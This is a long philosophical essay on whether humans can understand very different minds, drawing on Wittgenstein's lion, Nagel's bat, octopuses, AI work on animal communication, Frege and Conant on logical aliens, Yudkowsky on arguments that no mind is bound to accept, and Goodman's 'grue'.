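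If they lived among us, they would also have good evidence that our talk about physics meant something. It would come from the same people whose remarks about dinner and the weather they already understood, often in the same conversation, and the machines those people built with its help would work. Davidson allowed that we can make sense of a failure of translation when it is local and there is "a background of generally successful translation" around it. So his argument is strongest against a language with nothing in common with ours, where we would have little reason to think that anybody was speaking. But if linguists had translated a signal from a star as far as a passage about counting, that passage would give them a reason to believe that the untranslatable one after it meant something too.

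## Whether understanding requires a shared life and shared experience

Even if Quine's linguist could translate every sentence she hears into English, she might still find the speakers baffling. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked on this kind of failure in *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953: "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it."

Taken on its own, Wittgenstein's remark looks false, because a lion that said "I'm hungry" would be easy to understand. Sandis (2025) reports in *Understanding the Lion for Real* that many critics accuse Wittgenstein of knowing nothing about animals. One complaint is that if he had watched some lions, he would have found that people can learn to understand them quite well.

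### What Wittgenstein meant by the lion

Wittgenstein's remarks just before his remark about the lion are about people. He says that when we see someone writhing in pain from an obvious cause, we don't think that his feelings are hidden from us. But sometimes "one human being can be a complete enigma to another". Travellers discover this in a country with very strange traditions, even if they have mastered the language. "We can't find our feet with them," he writes, and he says this is not because we don't know what they are saying to themselves. He then says that the sentence "I can't know what is going on in him" expresses a conviction without giving reasons for it.

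Hans-Johann Glock takes Wittgenstein's remark about the lion to be about translation. On his reading, if lions had a language of growls and roars, we could never learn it because they live so differently from us. *God, Lions, and Englishwomen* (Schroeder 2018) gives two reasons to doubt this reading. First, Wittgenstein wrote that we could not understand the lion, and did not mention its language. Second, he held that we could not call noises a language if we could not learn to understand them, a view close to Davidson's.

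Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker read the remark as a claim about forms of life, Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared activities and reactions in which words have their use. An explorer in an unknown country, for example, can recognise an order only by what happens around it. One person speaks, and another does something, or refuses and gets into trouble. Wittgenstein said that people who share a language agree in their form of life, by which he did not mean that they share opinions. Neighbours who quarrel about politics still agree about what counts as a promise, a question or an insult.

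On Baker and Hacker's reading, lions behave so differently from us that no noise they made could count as speech, and the talking lions of fairy tales are just people who look like lions. The writer Stephen Budiansky, quoted in Animal Survival International's *We're close to translating animal languages*, similarly thought that we probably could understand a talking lion, but "he just would not be a lion any more". Schroeder finds the point plausible but doubts that Wittgenstein was making it, since someone who believed that time travel was impossible would hardly say that time travellers could not reach the eighteenth century.

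Schroeder thinks the target is the idea that understanding others means seeing what is hidden in their minds, and Steven Burns had argued for a similar reading in 1994. If understanding worked that way, a lion that put all its thoughts into words would stop being puzzling. But a male lion that takes over a pride often kills the previous male's cubs. Schroeder points out that if we found this strange, hearing the lion announce that it was about to kill the cubs would hardly help.

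Wittgenstein's manuscripts support this reading. In an early draft, he writes that the lion becomes an enigma to us "through a certain kind of behaviour". In a later draft, he follows the remark about the lion by saying that even if someone expressed everything "within him", we wouldn't necessarily understand him.

This reading also makes the remark less gloomy. Burns thought humans and talking lions would need years to build the shared practices that normal understanding relies on, but he did not say they never could. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Peter Winch about a people who believe each person's soul is in a small piece of wood. Anyone who loses the wood prepares for burial. An outsider can translate every word of this and still find it senseless. Winch suggested it might help to think of someone who has lost an engagement ring and feels guilt out of all proportion to the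 price of the metal.

### Hunger, pain and jokes

Lions and people both get hungry, feel pain and run from danger. *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats* (Sandis, 2015) adds birth, death, sex and thirst to the list, but not marriage or religion. By Wittgenstein's own account, an interpreter starts from shared behaviour, so we could begin to interpret a lion that talked about a thorn in its paw.

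This is a good objection to the claim that we would understand nothing a lion said. But we might understand each remark and still not see why anyone would make it. Sandis illustrates this with a joke from the cartoon *Futurama*, in which two aliens watch the sitcom *Friends* and laugh in the right places. Then one asks why Ross, the largest friend, does not simply eat the other five.

Predicting someone isn't enough for understanding them either. Schroeder's example is a shop assistant in a Monty Python sketch who puts a bag over his head whenever he hears the word "mattress". He is perfectly predictable, but nobody knows why he does it. Sometimes even knowing a person's reasons isn't enough. We may know that a colleague meant a remark as a joke, and why he thought people would like it, and still wonder how anyone could find it funny. Schroeder says that understanding someone, in the most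 demanding sense, means being able to imagine doing what they did.

Few people meet that standard with everyone they know, and Wittgenstein himself often failed to. In 1949 he wrote to his friend Piero Sraffa that if some people looked like elephants and others like cats or fish, nobody would expect them to understand each other. Most communication doesn't require meeting that standard. If a lion shouted "Fire!", the warning could save our lives even if we never came to share the lion's sense of humor.

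### Nagel's bat

A lion sees and hears much as we do, but Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, chose an animal with a sense humans lack. Most bats find their way by sonar. They make rapid, high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to judge the distance, size, shape, movement and texture of objects, about as precisely as we do by sight. Nagel's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature.
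2. Bats are conscious.
3. So there is something it is like to be a bat, which includes what it is like to perceive by sonar.
4. We can conceive of what an experience is like only by taking up the point of view of a creature that has it.
5. To take up another creature's point of view we must imagine it, and our imagination has only our own experience to work with.
6. Bat sonar is unlike anything we experience.
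7. So there are facts about what it is like to be a bat that we cannot fully conceive.

Nagel defended the fifth premise by trying to imagine being a bat. He could picture himself with webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. But he was only imagining what it would be like for him to behave like a bat, and he wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat.

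The sixth premise is too strong, and Nagel qualified it in a footnote. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane. Anyone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's much finer sonar is like. Nagel accepted that our conception of another creature's experience can be partial, and that even our conception of other people's experience is only partial.

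David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow disputed the conclusion. They held that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to imagine, remember and recognise it. If so, a zoologist who knew everything else about bats would lack a skill rather than a fact, much like someone who has read every book about swimming but can't swim. Brian Loar replied that we also use this knowledge in reasoning. Someone with toothache can think, "If this is what pain feels like, I hope that bats don't feel it." The first half of that thought seems to describe how things are, and it is hard to see how a skill could do that. Loar's reply seems right, but philosophers still dispute whether the knowledge concerns a new fact or an old fact thought of in a new way.

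Some people doubt that there could be facts we can't conceive. Nagel asked them to imagine intelligent Martians, by which he meant any extraterrestrials completely different from us, trying to work out what it is like to be human. They might fail, and decide that humans have only a few general kinds of mental state, such as perception and appetite. We know they would be wrong, because we know what it is like to be us. Nagel's story of the nine-year-olds, published twelve years later, works the same way.

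Nagel used the bat to approach his main subject, the relation between mind and body. Physicists explained lightning by setting aside how it looks, so a Martian without eyes could understand their theory as well as we do. But if we set aside how an experience seems to the creature that has it, we set aside the thing we wanted to explain. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how experiences could be physical, not that they aren't. In the preface to a new edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) complains that readers sometimes take him to put consciousness beyond the reach of science, when he thinks science should expand to include it.

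Nagel ended the 1974 essay by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a way to describe experiences to creatures that can't have them. Comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" would be of little use, but describing the structure of experience is more promising. We can tell a person blind from birth that orange lies between red and yellow, and that colours differ in brightness as well as hue. We might describe a bat's sonar in the same way, by saying which echoes the bat finds similar and which it can't tell apart. Nagel expected that such a description would always leave something out.

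### Missing the point and missing the feel

Nagel's bat and Wittgenstein's lion illustrate different failures of understanding. We may not know what an experience is like for a creature whose senses we don't share, such as the bat, but two minds with different senses can still exchange facts about the things they both perceive. A human and an eyeless Martian, for example, could agree on where lightning will strike and whether to shelter from it. The lion illustrates the lack of a shared life, where we may know exactly what someone has told us and have no idea why it matters.

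Either failure can occur without the other. A woman born blind who has always lived in London doesn't know what red looks like, but she knows why a driver swears at a red light. A traveller may see the same colours as everyone around him and not understand why a red dress has caused a scandal.

Missing the point of a remark usually hinders conversation more. People rarely explain why they are saying something, because they expect the listener to understand. The blind Londoner can fill in what a driver leaves unsaid, but the traveller may reply to something the driver didn't mean, or apologise for the wrong thing.

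### Octopuses

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote in *Other Minds* (2016) that meeting an octopus is probably the closest we will come to meeting an intelligent alien. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived roughly 600 million years ago and was probably a small, flat, worm-like creature. Large nervous systems therefore evolved separately in the two lines. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, which can taste what they touch and control some of their own movements.

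When Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, he took for granted that each bat has a single point of view. His question is harder to answer for an octopus. Godfrey-Smith suggests that an octopus's arms may be partly itself and partly something else that it can only steer. We already lack the experience of tasting with our arms, and if he is right, we may not even know how many points of view we are trying to imagine.

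An octopus's life is also very unlike ours. Most octopuses live alone, and many die within a year or two. But people who spend time with octopuses can make some sense of their behaviour. Godfrey-Smith describes an octopus in a New Zealand laboratory that took a dislike to one member of staff and squirted water at her whenever she walked past. People could recognise the dislike without a theory of octopus experience. Another octopus, off the coast of Australia, took hold of a diver's hand and led him across the sea floor for ten minutes, until they reached its den. This is much more puzzling, because it might have been curiosity or a misdirected piece of some other behaviour, and it is hard to say what evidence would decide between them.

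The squirting is easier to interpret because humans also try to drive away what annoys them. We know of no human habit like the tour, though we might find one if we knew octopuses better. The octopuses can't tell us, and as far as anyone knows they have nothing like a language. Whales and dolphins are a better test of whether translation requires shared experience, because they exchange complicated sounds all their lives.

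### Translating animals with AI

Project CETI's *Listen to the whales* says the organisation aims to use machine learning and robotics to listen to sperm whales and translate their communication. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Could Finally Let Us Talk with Animals*, part of the reason for optimism is that in 2017 researchers found ways to translate between human languages without any examples of translated text. A computer represents each word as a point, placing words with similar uses close together. It then rotates one language's cloud of points until it lines up with another's, and words that land in the same place are probably translations of each other.

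The method works because the clouds have similar shapes, largely because English and Spanish speakers both talk about mothers, bread and rain. Nobody knows whether the sounds of sperm whales form a cloud shaped like ours. A computer that has only recordings of the whales is in much the same position as an octopus imagined by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. The octopus taps an undersea cable and learns the patterns in people's messages without ever seeing what the messages are about.

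Sandis, in *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals*, rejects the idea that AI could turn animal sounds into human language. He thinks that dogs grasp some of our concepts and that animals may have others that we lack, because "to share a concept is to share a form of life". Some owners teach their dogs to press electronic buttons that each play a recorded word, but Sandis doesn't think this translates anything either. Wittgenstein suggested that a child learns to say "I am in pain" as a replacement for crying. Sandis thinks that pressing a button is likewise a new way for the dog to ask for what it wants, replacing whining and pawing.

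Experiments with these buttons fit his account fairly well. Federico Rossano and his colleagues found that many dogs respond appropriately to words such as "outside" and "play", whether the owner says the word or a stranger presses the button. Pilcher (2026) reports in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* that critics say this doesn't show what the words mean to the dog. But a dog that looks at the door when it hears "outside" has understood enough to go for a walk. Dogs and people have shared houses, walks and mealtimes for thousands of years, so even on Sandis's view they should share a few concepts.

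Wild animals are a harder case. Pilcher describes the work of Laela Sayigh and her colleagues, who have studied the bottlenose dolphins of Sarasota Bay in Florida for decades. Each dolphin has a signature whistle that works rather like a name, and the team has recorded more than 250. About half the whistles of free-swimming dolphins are not signature whistles, and the researchers found 20 new types among these, each used by several dolphins. To find out what the whistles do, they play them underwater and film the dolphins' reactions from drones, much as Quine's linguist says "Gavagai?" and watches her informant. In 2025 they reported early signs that one whistle is an alarm, because dolphins tended to swim away from it, and that another is a kind of query that dolphins make when they meet something unexpected.

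AI has so far been better at sorting animal sounds than at interpreting them. Nautilus reports that a model called NatureLM-audio can identify crows in a recording, along with their number, age and type of call, but not what the call means. Sperm whales communicate in short patterns of clicks called codas. Researchers have catalogued about 22 types, and the two most common make up about two-thirds of all recordings. Nobody knows what any of them means, according to Maier (2026) in *Listening to the Deep*. He describes a 2026 study in which Gašper Beguš and colleagues trained an AI model to produce realistic codas, then examined which features of the sound it relied on. This may show biologists which differences between codas to investigate, but they will still have to study the whales to find out whether those differences matter.

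So Sandis is probably right that no computer will turn recordings alone into English sentences, but his argument doesn't rule out partial translation. Sayigh's team made progress by connecting sounds with events that matter to both dolphins and people, such as danger and the arrival of a stranger. Wittgenstein's explorer would have started with such events too. The same approach might work with whales. *Sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby* (Baisas, 2026) reports on one event that both species notice. If biologists found a coda that whales made only when a ship was coming, and other whales dived when they heard it, "ship" would be a fair translation for a sailor's purposes. A sailor who wanted to know how the engine sounds to an animal that hunts squid by sonar in the deep sea would need something more like Nagel's objective phenomenology.

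## Minds that reason by different rules

Whales and sailors live very differently, but they presumably share some rules of reasoning, so a whale that hears a ship coming wouldn't also believe that no ship is coming. In the introduction to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined meeting beings "whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours", and said he would call this "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

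Philosophers now call such a being a logical alien. Bruno (2022) explains in *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us* that the puzzle concerns beings who violate the laws of logic altogether. An occasional mistake wouldn't make someone a logical alien, since people commit fallacies every day and often see the error when someone points it out.

### Frege's new kind of madness

Frege was attacking psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how human minds happen to work. One of his examples was the law of identity, which he stated as "Every object is identical with itself". On the psychologistic view, the law means that people in 1893 find it impossible to regard an object as different from itself. Frege pointed out that this version refers to people and a date, while the original refers to neither. The original could also be true even if everybody rejected it, because being true is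 different from being taken to be true.

A believer in psychologism should find logical aliens no more troubling than cows, which digest food differently from us, since the aliens have their laws and we have ours. Frege replied by asking which of us would be right. Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, explains why this is awkward for Frege's opponent. If he accepts the question, he admits a standard of correctness that isn't a fact about anyone's psychology. If he rejects it, he can no longer say that his own theory is true, only that people like him can't help believing it, and the aliens may be unable to help rejecting it.

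Frege also accused his opponent of both accepting and doubting the law of identity. The opponent says that we cannot help accepting it, and then adds that it is true only for us. But anyone who accepts the law must think that those who deny it are wrong.

This argument works well against psychologism, but it leaves open whether logical aliens could exist. They might exist and be wrong about nearly everything.

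### Disagreement or noise

Conant finds a stronger argument in Frege. Suppose one of the aliens says something that our linguist translates as "This stone is not identical with itself". Either this contradicts what we believe about the stone or it doesn't.

If an alien's sentence contradicts one of ours, the two can't both be true. A linguist can find this logical relation only by assuming that the alien's word for "not" works much as ours does, so the alien shares enough of our logic to contradict us. If she assumes nothing about the logic of the alien's speech, she can report only that the alien makes different noises from ours, and she has no evidence that it is thinking at all. Conant says that such noises would no more disagree with ours than "the moos of two different cows" disagree with each other.

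The dilemma resembles Davidson's claim that an interpreter has to assume much agreement before she can find any disagreement. The dilemma is strongest when applied to a being that shares none of our logic. A being that rejected only one logical law could still contradict us, and we could probably work out which law it had rejected.

Conant went further. He thinks that the natural conclusion, that illogical thought is impossible, undermines itself. To deny something, we have to understand what we are denying, so if "illogical thought" makes no sense, neither does "illogical thought is impossible". Descartes had tried to get round a similar difficulty. He believed that God could have made contradictions true, although humans cannot conceive how, and he compared this to touching a mountain that is too big to put our arms around. Conant, following the early Wittgenstein, doubts that there is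 any such possibility for us to fail to grasp. He therefore answers neither yes nor no when asked whether there could be logical aliens. Strandberg (2021) writes in a review of *The Logical Alien* that the people who have played with the idea have not made clear what they are trying to imagine.

*The Logical Alien* (2020) reprints Conant's paper with essays by eight critics and about 700 pages of his replies. In another review of the book, Spinelli objects to the last step of the argument. He borrows the philosopher Edmund Husserl's distinction between nonsense, such as "but or home", and absurdity, such as "round square". We know there are no round squares because we understand the phrase. "Logical alien" could be absurd in the same way, in which case we could say that no such being is possible.

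Proof by contradiction supports Spinelli. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. She couldn't do this if the supposition meant nothing. Conant could reply that she relies on logic at every step, while someone who supposes that logic itself fails has no rules left for deriving a contradiction. That reply seems right about a being with no logic at all, but it doesn't apply to a being that lacks only one law of logic.

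Barry Stroud, one of the eight critics, doubts that anyone could explain why logical laws are necessary. If the explanation is a fact about our brains or God's wishes, the laws depend on something that could have been otherwise. If it is another necessary truth, we still have to explain why that truth is necessary. If Stroud is right, we can't use Frege's dilemma to explain why logic binds every mind, only to challenge people to describe a mind without logic.

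Peter Sullivan, another of the critics, had earlier raised a different worry. If logic only states the rules people already follow when they reason, then its authority seems to come from human practice, which is a social version of the view Frege attacked. Pearson (2011) answers in *Logic and Intelligibility* that the rules are part of our practice because they are valid, not the other way round. This preserves Frege's distinction between being true and being taken to be true, though a logical alien could presumably say the same about its own rules.

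### Contradictions and bad translations

Quine reached a similar conclusion by thinking about how a translator would identify a language's word for "not". She looks for a word that turns any short sentence a speaker accepts into one he rejects, and vice versa. For "and", she looks for a word that joins two sentences into one that he accepts exactly when he accepts both parts.

Suppose she reports that the speakers accept a sentence she translates as "It is raining and it is not raining". By her test for "and", they must accept both halves. But then the word she translated as "not" fails her test for "not", because adding it to a sentence they accept has produced another sentence they accept. She should conclude that she has made a mistake. Similarly, when we ask a friend in English whether he is happy and he answers "yes and no", we assume that he is happy about some things and unhappy about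 others.

Quine's claim is weaker than Frege's. Pearson explains that for Frege, beings who did not recognise the laws of logic would not be thinking. For Quine, a translation that has people asserting a plain contradiction is probably a bad one, because the contradiction is so obviously false. The same would apply to a translation that had people calling red things blue. Quine had also argued that any belief, including a law of logic, could in principle be revised. In 1970, however, he wrote that a logician who tries to deny a law of classical logic only changes the subject. According to *Analyticity, Undeniability, and Truth* (2020), many of his readers thought he was backsliding.

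A few people knowingly accept contradictions. The philosopher Graham Priest believes that the sentence "This sentence is not true" is both true and not true. In classical logic, a single contradiction implies every sentence, including "The moon is made of cheese", so Priest rejects the rules that allow this. His readers can follow him because he rejects nearly all the contradictions they reject. So Quine's advice is a good rule of thumb for translators, but it has exceptions.

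Wannberg, a clinical psychologist who also reviewed *The Logical Alien*, regrets that a book of more than a thousand pages contains no test of its arguments on real cases, such as scientific revolutions or the delusions of psychiatric patients. Spinelli mentions a real case milder than either, that of intuitionists, the mathematicians and logicians who reject the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. They object, for instance, to a famous proof, using √2 raised to the power √2, that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can give a rational number.

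1. If this number is rational, it is the example we wanted.
2. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again. The result is √2 raised to the power (√2 × √2), which is √2 squared, or 2. That is rational, so we have an example again.
3. The number is either rational or irrational, so there is an example either way.

Most mathematicians are satisfied. An intuitionist objects to the third step, because the proof never establishes which of the two cases holds and so never produces an example. (She accepts the result, because other proofs do produce one.)

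Classical and intuitionist logicians follow different rules, and nobody doubts that both are thinking. They can even translate each other. In the basic logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", a statement has a classical proof exactly when an intuitionist can prove that its denial is false. Quine would say that the two sides mean different things by "or" and "not", while intuitionists generally think they have found a mistake. Whoever is right, each side knows which steps the other will reject. *Are There Grounds of Logical Necessity?* (2023) argues that every logical alien is either straightforward and unproblematic or something we could not recognise as logical, and intuitionists belong to the straightforward kind.

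### The wood-sellers

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein described people who seem to reason more strangely than any intuitionist. They price piles of wood by the area of ground each pile covers, regardless of its height, so a tall stack would cost more if someone spread the same logs out.

| | Ground covered | Height | Volume | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked | 2 m² | 2 m | 4 m³ | £20 |
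| Spread out | 8 m² | 0.5 m | 4 m³ | £80 |

Wittgenstein imagined people who price wood by the area a pile covers, and wondered how he could convince them that a pile covering more ground isn't really more wood. He might spread out a small pile in front of them, but they might answer that now it is a lot of wood and costs more, and that would be the end of the matter. He thought we would then probably say that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have a different system of payment.

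If so, they are not logical aliens. They multiply eight by ten correctly, and they reason from a larger area to a higher price as we would. If "more wood" means wood that covers more ground, their claim about the spread-out pile is true. A car park may likewise ignore height and charge the same for a tall van as for a low sports car, and nobody thinks the attendant is mad.

Stroud argued in 1965 that the story is harder to fill in than it looks. As Riegelnik explains in *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, Stroud thought Wittgenstein was avoiding both Frege's view, on which the wood-sellers must be insane, and the view that they simply have their own way of counting and inferring. Their behaviour becomes hard to understand if they mean by "more" what we do, because a plank must then become more wood when someone turns it from its edge onto its flat side. A man could pick up as much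 wood as he can lift, drop it, and find that he had been carrying more than he can lift. Stroud also asked whether the wood-sellers think they shrink when they stand on one foot.

Their answers to such questions would help us translate their words. If they say that the spread-out logs weigh the same and will burn for just as long, then by "more" they mean a larger area. If they expect the logs to burn four times as long, they probably mean what we mean by "more" but have a false belief about wood, which burning the logs for a winter should correct. If they say that the amount has both grown and stayed the same, using "amount" in the same sense both times, Quine advises us to suspect our translation.

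None of these answers requires a different logic. It is still puzzling why anyone would run a timber trade this way, since a customer could buy the tall stack for £20, knock it over and sell it for £80. As with Wittgenstein's lion, we may understand every word these people say without seeing the point of what they do.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the two characters discuss an argument from Euclid, and the Tortoise refuses to draw the conclusion. Carroll taught mathematics at Oxford under his real name, Charles Dodgson.

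- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles thinks the Tortoise has overlooked the connection between the premises and the conclusion, so he asks the Tortoise to grant another premise.

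- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. But the Tortoise still won't accept Z. He says somebody might accept A, B and C without seeing that Z follows from them. So Achilles asks him to accept one more premise.

- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants this too. Achilles declares triumphantly that Logic would now force the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic tells him is worth writing down, so they need a fifth premise, and months later Achilles is still writing.

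Achilles mistakenly treats a rule of inference as another thing for the Tortoise to believe. Someone who follows the rule goes from A and B to Z. Once Achilles writes the rule down as C, it is one more sentence on the list, and the Tortoise still needs a rule for using it. Similarly, a computer file containing A, B and C will never produce Z, however many "if" sentences we add, unless a program acts on them. Frege understood this and, as Conant notes, wrote his rules of inference in ordinary prose instead of his logical notation, because the system rested on them and so could not express them.

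The Tortoise looks like a logical alien, but he reasons very well when it suits him. He grants "if A and B are true, Z must be true", grants A and B, and refuses Z. If someone always did this, we would have good reason to doubt that he understood the word "if". But the Tortoise defends his refusal with the same kind of inference that he refuses to make about the triangle: if he has not yet granted D, he need not accept Z, and he has not yet granted D. A creature that never made such inferences couldn't have kept the argument going. Nor could anyone have argued it into making them, because an argument has no effect on a listener who doesn't already draw conclusions.

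### An argument that would convince any mind

Yudkowsky (2008), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, argued that no argument on any subject would convince every possible mind. He was responding to people who hoped that any sufficiently advanced AI would discover the right morality for itself, so that nobody would need to build it in.

He began with his earlier counting argument that, for any given argument, at least one of the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer almost certainly rejects it. But a large number of possible minds doesn't guarantee an exception. If something must make certain simple inferences to count as a mind, then every mind makes them, however many minds there are.

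Yudkowsky's second argument is better, because it explains how to build a mind that rejects the argument. When a mind accepts an argument, something physical happens in it. Suppose that at a certain moment a transistor puts out +3 volts, which means that the mind agrees. We could build a nearly identical mind in which, at that moment, a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets the output to −3 volts, which means that the mind disagrees. This breaks no law of physics. For the argument to convince every possible mind, Yudkowsky says, a little blue woman would have to appear from nowhere and strangle the grey man. He concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

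He thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a reasonable ghost inside every machine that could look over the machine's program and overrule the bad parts. But removing all of a mind's assumptions and ways of reasoning would leave something like a rock, not a perfectly impartial philosopher.

Frege could have accepted most of this, since he insisted that a law can be true even if everyone takes it to be false. Yudkowsky likewise holds that whether the sky is blue is not a matter of opinion, even if some possible mind could never be persuaded that it is.

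### Minds that reason against induction

Yudkowsky also described minds that obey the same laws of probability as we do but reach different conclusions. Suppose someone draws five balls from a barrel, four of them red and one white. A common way to estimate the chance that the next ball is red, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to add one to the number of red balls drawn and divide by the number of draws plus two. That gives (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Yudkowsky says that another mind could arrive at 2/7.

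The two minds would differ in what they believed before the first draw. Laplace's rule is correct for someone who initially thinks every proportion of red balls is equally likely. Suppose the other mind was certain that the barrel held six red balls and six white ones, and that nobody was putting the drawn balls back. After the five draws, it would know that two of the seven remaining balls were red, so it would put the chance of drawing red next at 2/7.

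This mind isn't strange if it was right about the barrel. But we can imagine a mind that reasons this way about everything, so that the more often something has happened, the less the mind expects it to happen again. It could use Laplace's rule in reverse, adding one to the number of times the thing has *not* happened. After 98 sunrises in 98 mornings, a follower of Laplace would put the chance of another at 99/100, and this mind would put it at 1/100.

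Such a mind need not contradict itself or break any law of probability. Frege's dilemma doesn't apply to it, because it shares our logic and disagrees with us about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Experience won't correct it. Each sunrise surprises it and makes it more confident that there won't be another. If we point out that its method has always failed, it can answer that the method is therefore likely to work next time. Yudkowsky tells this as a joke, but our own defence of induction is not much better. We trust induction largely because it has worked before, which is itself an inductive argument, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century.

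A mind probably could not reason like this about everything. It would expect bread to stop being nourishing and words to change their meanings overnight. It would distrust its memory more with every accurate recollection, so it could hardly keep count of the sunrises. Reasoning against induction about a few subjects is much easier, and gamblers do it when they decide that red is due after a long run of black.

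### Whether the altered machine still reasons

The main objection to Yudkowsky is that changing a machine until it rejects an argument may turn it into something that no longer reasons. Suppose the argument is the one about the triangle, and the grey man changes a single signal. The machine still treats the two sides as equal whenever it measures or builds anything, and says "no" only when asked about Z. It seems to have accepted the conclusion and to have a fault in how it answers.

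Suppose instead that its engineers change everything that depends on Z. The machine now accepts A, B and "if A and B are true, Z must be true", but it never says or does anything that relies on Z. Because the argument is so short, we have reason to doubt that the machine understands "if". If it treated every argument this way, we would have no reason to think it understood anything. The objection therefore succeeds for a small core of simple inferences that any reasoner has to make most of the time.

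It fails for long arguments and for arguments that weigh evidence. A mind can reject one of those and still reason excellently about everything else. The astronomer Fred Hoyle helped work out how stars make the chemical elements, but he rejected the Big Bang theory until he died in 2001, decades after most of his colleagues had accepted it, and nobody concluded that he couldn't think. It is easy to imagine a machine as able as Hoyle whose mind no evidence could change on one question.

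If accepting good arguments is part of what "rational" means, we can't know that a machine is rational until we have seen which arguments it accepts. The claim that a fully rational mind would accept every good argument therefore doesn't help us predict what a particular machine will accept. And a powerful machine that rejects good arguments would be no safer to live with if we decided not to call it a reasoner.

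A more useful test is whether the machine can do difficult things in a complicated world. A mind that reasoned against induction about everything could not design a bridge or plan a journey. So any machine capable enough to worry about probably makes most of the simple inferences that we make, and expects familiar patterns to continue. We could use those shared inferences and expectations to argue with it. But two capable machines could still start from different assumptions, as the two minds did at the barrel, and draw different conclusions from the same evidence. One of them could also have a fixed belief that never interferes with its work. Good arguments alone therefore do not guarantee that a capable machine will accept our conclusions, even when they are true. It also has to be built or trained so that those arguments persuade it.

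## Concepts that one mind has and another lacks

Two minds can follow the same rules of reasoning, look at the same evidence and still reach different conclusions because they sort things into different kinds. A botanist classes a tomato as a fruit and a cook classes it as a vegetable, but each can explain the other's word, so dictionary definitions are enough to resolve the difference. A physicist in 1600 had no concept of voltage and would have needed a course of lessons to learn it. As far as anyone knows, no lessons could teach a dog the concept of a mortgage.

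An "alien concept" can mean a different grouping of familiar things, a concept we lack but could learn, or a concept we could never grasp. Only the third kind would permanently limit understanding.

### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known example of a strange grouping in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He picked a future time, which we can take to be the start of 2050, and defined the word "grue". A thing is grue if and only if one of these is true:

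- someone examines it before 2050, and it is green
- nobody examines it before 2050, and it is blue

"Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged.

| | Someone examines it before 2050 | Nobody examines it before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

A grue thing doesn't have to change colour. An emerald that a jeweller examined last year is grue because it is green, and it can stay green for ever.

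Something is "grue" if it is examined before 2050 and is green, or is not examined before 2050 and is blue. Suppose jewellers have examined 10,000 emeralds before 2050 and found every one green. Every one was therefore also grue. An English speaker concludes that all emeralds are probably green, and so expects a stone first dug up in 2050 to be green. Someone who speaks in terms of "grue" concludes from the same emeralds that all emeralds are probably grue, and so expects the stone dug up in 2050 to be blue. Both speakers have generalised from 10,000 cases with no exceptions.

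Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word artificial. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". He would define a green thing as one that is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and bleen otherwise. The top row of the table shows that this definition is correct.

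The two speakers can therefore define each other's words exactly, so Davidson's argument about untranslatable languages does not apply to them. They would also agree about every stone they saw before 2050. Quine's linguist could write "green" in her dictionary for a word that means "grue" and discover the mistake only when the informant made a bet about the future.

Goodman thought that "green" is the better word for making predictions because people have already used it in so many predictions. This describes our habits, but it gives an alien with other habits no reason to change them. David Lewis's idea that some groupings are more natural than others gives a better answer, because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. There is also a practical difference, since someone who wakes in a room without a calendar can see that a stone is green but can't tell whether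 it is grue. A creature that saw grue directly would need eyes that registered the date or the stone's history, and it's hard to see why such eyes would evolve.

Milder versions of the problem are quite likely. An image classifier trained on photographs that show cows only in fields might learn a category that depends partly on the grass. It would label every photograph in its training data as we do, but would label a cow on a beach differently.

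### Alien content

Anyone who knows the words "green" and "blue" and can read a calendar can learn "grue" from its definition. An AI might also use concepts that nobody could define in any human language. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever call this alien content in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024). They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI medical records, weather data, crime reports, social media posts and traffic records. It finds a crucial factor and identifies a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure as instances of it. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name, or it might cut across everything we call disease or violence, so that we would struggle to work out what sort of thing it was.

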